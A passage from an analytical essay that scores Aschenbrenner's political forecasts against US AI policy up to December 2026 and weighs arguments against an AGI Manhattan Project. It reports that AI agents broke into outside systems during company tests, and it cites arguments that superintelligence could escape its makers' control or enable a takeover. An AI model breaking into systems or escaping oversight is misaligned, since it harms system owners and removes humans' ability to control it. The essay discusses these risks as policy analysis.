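| Stargate | Data centres for OpenAI | $500 billion planned, private | OpenAI and its investors | In scale and in the goal of AGI |
| Energy Department sites | Land and power for data centres | Private | The companies that build there | In name only |
| Genesis Mission | Faster scientific research | Hundreds of millions of dollars, federal | The Energy Department | In government control and secure sites |

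No government-run programme has the money and ambition to build AGI that Aschenbrenner described. Private companies have both, while the government runs a much smaller effort with a different aim. The essays are not needed to explain either effort, since OpenAI wanted computing power and the Energy Department had been applying AI to science for years.

### Control without ownership

The administration's requests to Congress also suggest that it was not planning a government project. In March 2026, the White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* asked lawmakers to ensure that security agencies had enough technical skill to understand the most advanced models, partly by consulting the companies that develop them. If officials had been preparing to build such a model themselves, they would presumably have asked for more.

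Six months later Washington was arguing about whether to slow down. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe how a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the industry to slow its work. OpenAI made a similar pledge and paused training of its most capable models. Companies also disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests. Trump had called the safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month, but on 29 September he signed an accord on model safety with the heads of the main AI companies.

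The accord was voluntary. That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and Florida went to court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

By early December members of Congress had put forward three larger proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer described them that month: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Schiff's bill would also require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies.

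These bills would make the government a powerful regulator of AGI. Officials could refuse permission for a model, but they would not decide what the company builds next, and the government would not own the result. The bills' sponsors are also worried about what American models might do, whereas the Commissioners worried that China would reach AGI first.

Private ownership has meanwhile become harder to undo. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has been publicly traded since 2004. A government that wanted to merge the labs in 2027 would have to compensate millions of shareholders for some of the most valuable companies in the world. In 2024 the companies were much smaller, and two of them were privately held.

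### How the essays' political forecasts have done

Several of Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have come true. His political forecasts have been less accurate so far, though the most important dates have not arrived.

Aschenbrenner was right that Washington would become alarmed, and roughly right about when. The Commission called for an AGI Manhattan Project sooner than he had expected anyone in Washington to, and the alarm came in September 2026. He had predicted that a frightened government would take over AGI development and speed it up. Instead, two companies responded to the alarm that September by promising to go slower, and the President responded by signing a voluntary agreement.

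He warned that the most important algorithmic secrets would leak to China within 12 to 24 months unless the companies tightened their defences. That period ended in June 2026. The forecast is almost impossible to score, because neither a thief nor a victim would announce a successful theft, and because the companies did improve their security. When Anthropic introduced stronger protection for its models' weights in May 2025, it acknowledged that the measures were not designed to stop the most capable state attackers. That is consistent with his view that companies could keep out ordinary spies but not the Chinese state. He thought the government would have to move researchers to secure sites and cut their data centres off from outside networks, but it has done neither.

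Export controls have held China back on chips more than Aschenbrenner suggested they would. He wrote that China's 7-nanometre chips were good enough and that it might make them on a large scale within a few years. More than two years later, the Commissioners found that Chinese chips still lagged behind American ones and that the gap in computing power was "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*). The "few years" he gave have not quite passed.

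US policy on those controls has been looser than a country fighting for survival would adopt. Stan reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips in China in the third quarter of 2026 before it stopped shipping them. The Commerce Department did not issue rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in places such as Malaysia until November. Aschenbrenner had insisted that the new computing clusters must be in the United States, but in 2025 the administration backed a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI as a partner. Officials who had accepted his argument about China would have found these decisions hard to justify.

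| Forecast in the essays | Date | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington asks whether it needs an AGI Manhattan Project | 2026 or 2027 | Happened, from 2024 |
| Key secrets leak to China unless the labs tighten security | June 2025 to June 2026 | Unknown |
| China may make adequate AI chips on a large scale | "A few years" from 2024 | Not yet, according to the Commission |
| Congress approves trillions for chips and power | During The Project | No; private investors paid |
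| Some form of government AGI project | 2027 or 2028 | Date not reached |
| Superintelligence | By 2030 | Date not reached |

The phrase "some form of government AGI project" is loose enough to be stretched later to fit whatever happens. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in 2027, an admirer could cite the federal evaluators inside the labs as evidence that the forecast was correct. A fairer test would be whether the government directs the work, for example by deciding which models the companies train. The government had not done this by December 2026, but the forecast runs to the end of 2028, and a serious attack or accident could change the politics in weeks.

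Even if the US government took over AGI development in 2028, that would be weak evidence that the essays had persuaded anyone, because a frightened government would probably do the same without them.

### The case against a Manhattan Project for AGI

The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks, replied to the Commission within days of its report. "An AGI race is a suicide race," he wrote. He argued that a system better than people at all thinking would also be better at AI research, so it could improve itself very fast. He added that nobody knows how to control such a system and that a race would leave no time to find out, so the AGI would hold the power rather than the winner. He wanted the United States to build powerful "tool AI", which would do particular jobs in science, medicine and defence and remain under human control.

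Responding to the recommendation, Tegmark accused the Commissioners of scientific fraud for suggesting that AGI was almost certainly controllable. That goes too far, since they did not discuss control at all, but the omission is still a failing. In the same set of recommendations, they asked Congress to have auditors look into the safety certificates of consumer products and medical devices imported from China, yet they did not ask for safety tests of a system meant to be more intelligent than any human.

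His argument also applies to the essays, though Aschenbrenner's safety case for a long lead answers part of it. The two men disagree about whether the problem of control can be solved in the months such a lead might provide, and whether the leader would stop. OpenAI's pause in September 2026, with rivals close behind, is mildly encouraging on the second point. But OpenAI was a company under public pressure, which is a very different position from that of a military programme that believes China is about to overtake it.

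In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Their objection to a Manhattan Project for AGI applies even if AGI can be controlled. They argue that rivals who saw a government project about to give one country a permanent advantage over all the others would spy on it, then sabotage it secretly, then attack its computers openly and, if all that failed, bomb the data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think a Manhattan Project would upset this standoff, partly because nobody can hide such a large complex of buildings and power lines from satellites.

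They argued against seeking a monopoly on superintelligence in general, so their argument applies to both the essays and the recommendation. It is most damaging to the essays, because a government that expected its enemy to gain the power to disarm it, as Aschenbrenner thought possible, would have strong reason to strike first. The Commissioners promised only "leadership", which sounds less threatening, though Chinese officials might not distinguish it from a monopoly.

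The deterrence theory also has problems. It works only if each side can tell how close the other is, and progress in algorithms is much harder to see than a building site. A sabotaged laboratory may also recover within months. Nor does the theory support leaving AGI to private companies, because China would have just as much reason to sabotage a company about to build superintelligence. Wang reported the talk in Washington at CSIS only two months after co-writing this case against a Manhattan Project.

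Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman responded to both texts in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argued that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are reasons not to. If superintelligence is powerful enough to decide the balance of power, racing towards it could provoke a war, and it is also powerful enough to escape its makers' control or let a small group in the winning country take over. They said a race makes all three dangers worse. They concluded that the United States and China are in a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that neither raced but will race if it expects the other to.

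Suppose, for illustration, that a country values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. Let *p* be the probability that the rival will hold back. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is better when *p* is more than two thirds. If winning alone were worth 5, as in a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be better whatever the rival did. The first disagreement is therefore about whether winning a race to superintelligence would be better than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman think it would be worse, because the winner might lose control of what it had built. If they are right, the better choice depends on *p*, and therefore on whether each country can check what the other is doing.

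Kuiken in effect argues that *p* is close to zero. He told a hearing on the 2024 report that "being the first mover on artificial general intelligence is critical", according to The Washington Times (2024), and the following May he said Americans should assume "at all times" that China's best work was hidden. On that assumption, a treaty would be worthless because China would cheat, and American restraint would give China the lead. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 gives this view some support, since it surprised many people who thought China was further behind.

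The weakness is in "at all times", because if officials must always assume a hidden Chinese programme, no inspection or intelligence report could ever show that restraint was safe, and the United States would have to race against a country that had stopped. This is the mistake behind the missile gap, and the Commission's own later findings give some reason to worry about it here. Two years after Helberg said that China was racing towards AGI, his former colleagues were writing about China's shortage of computing power and its success in using cheaper models in factories.
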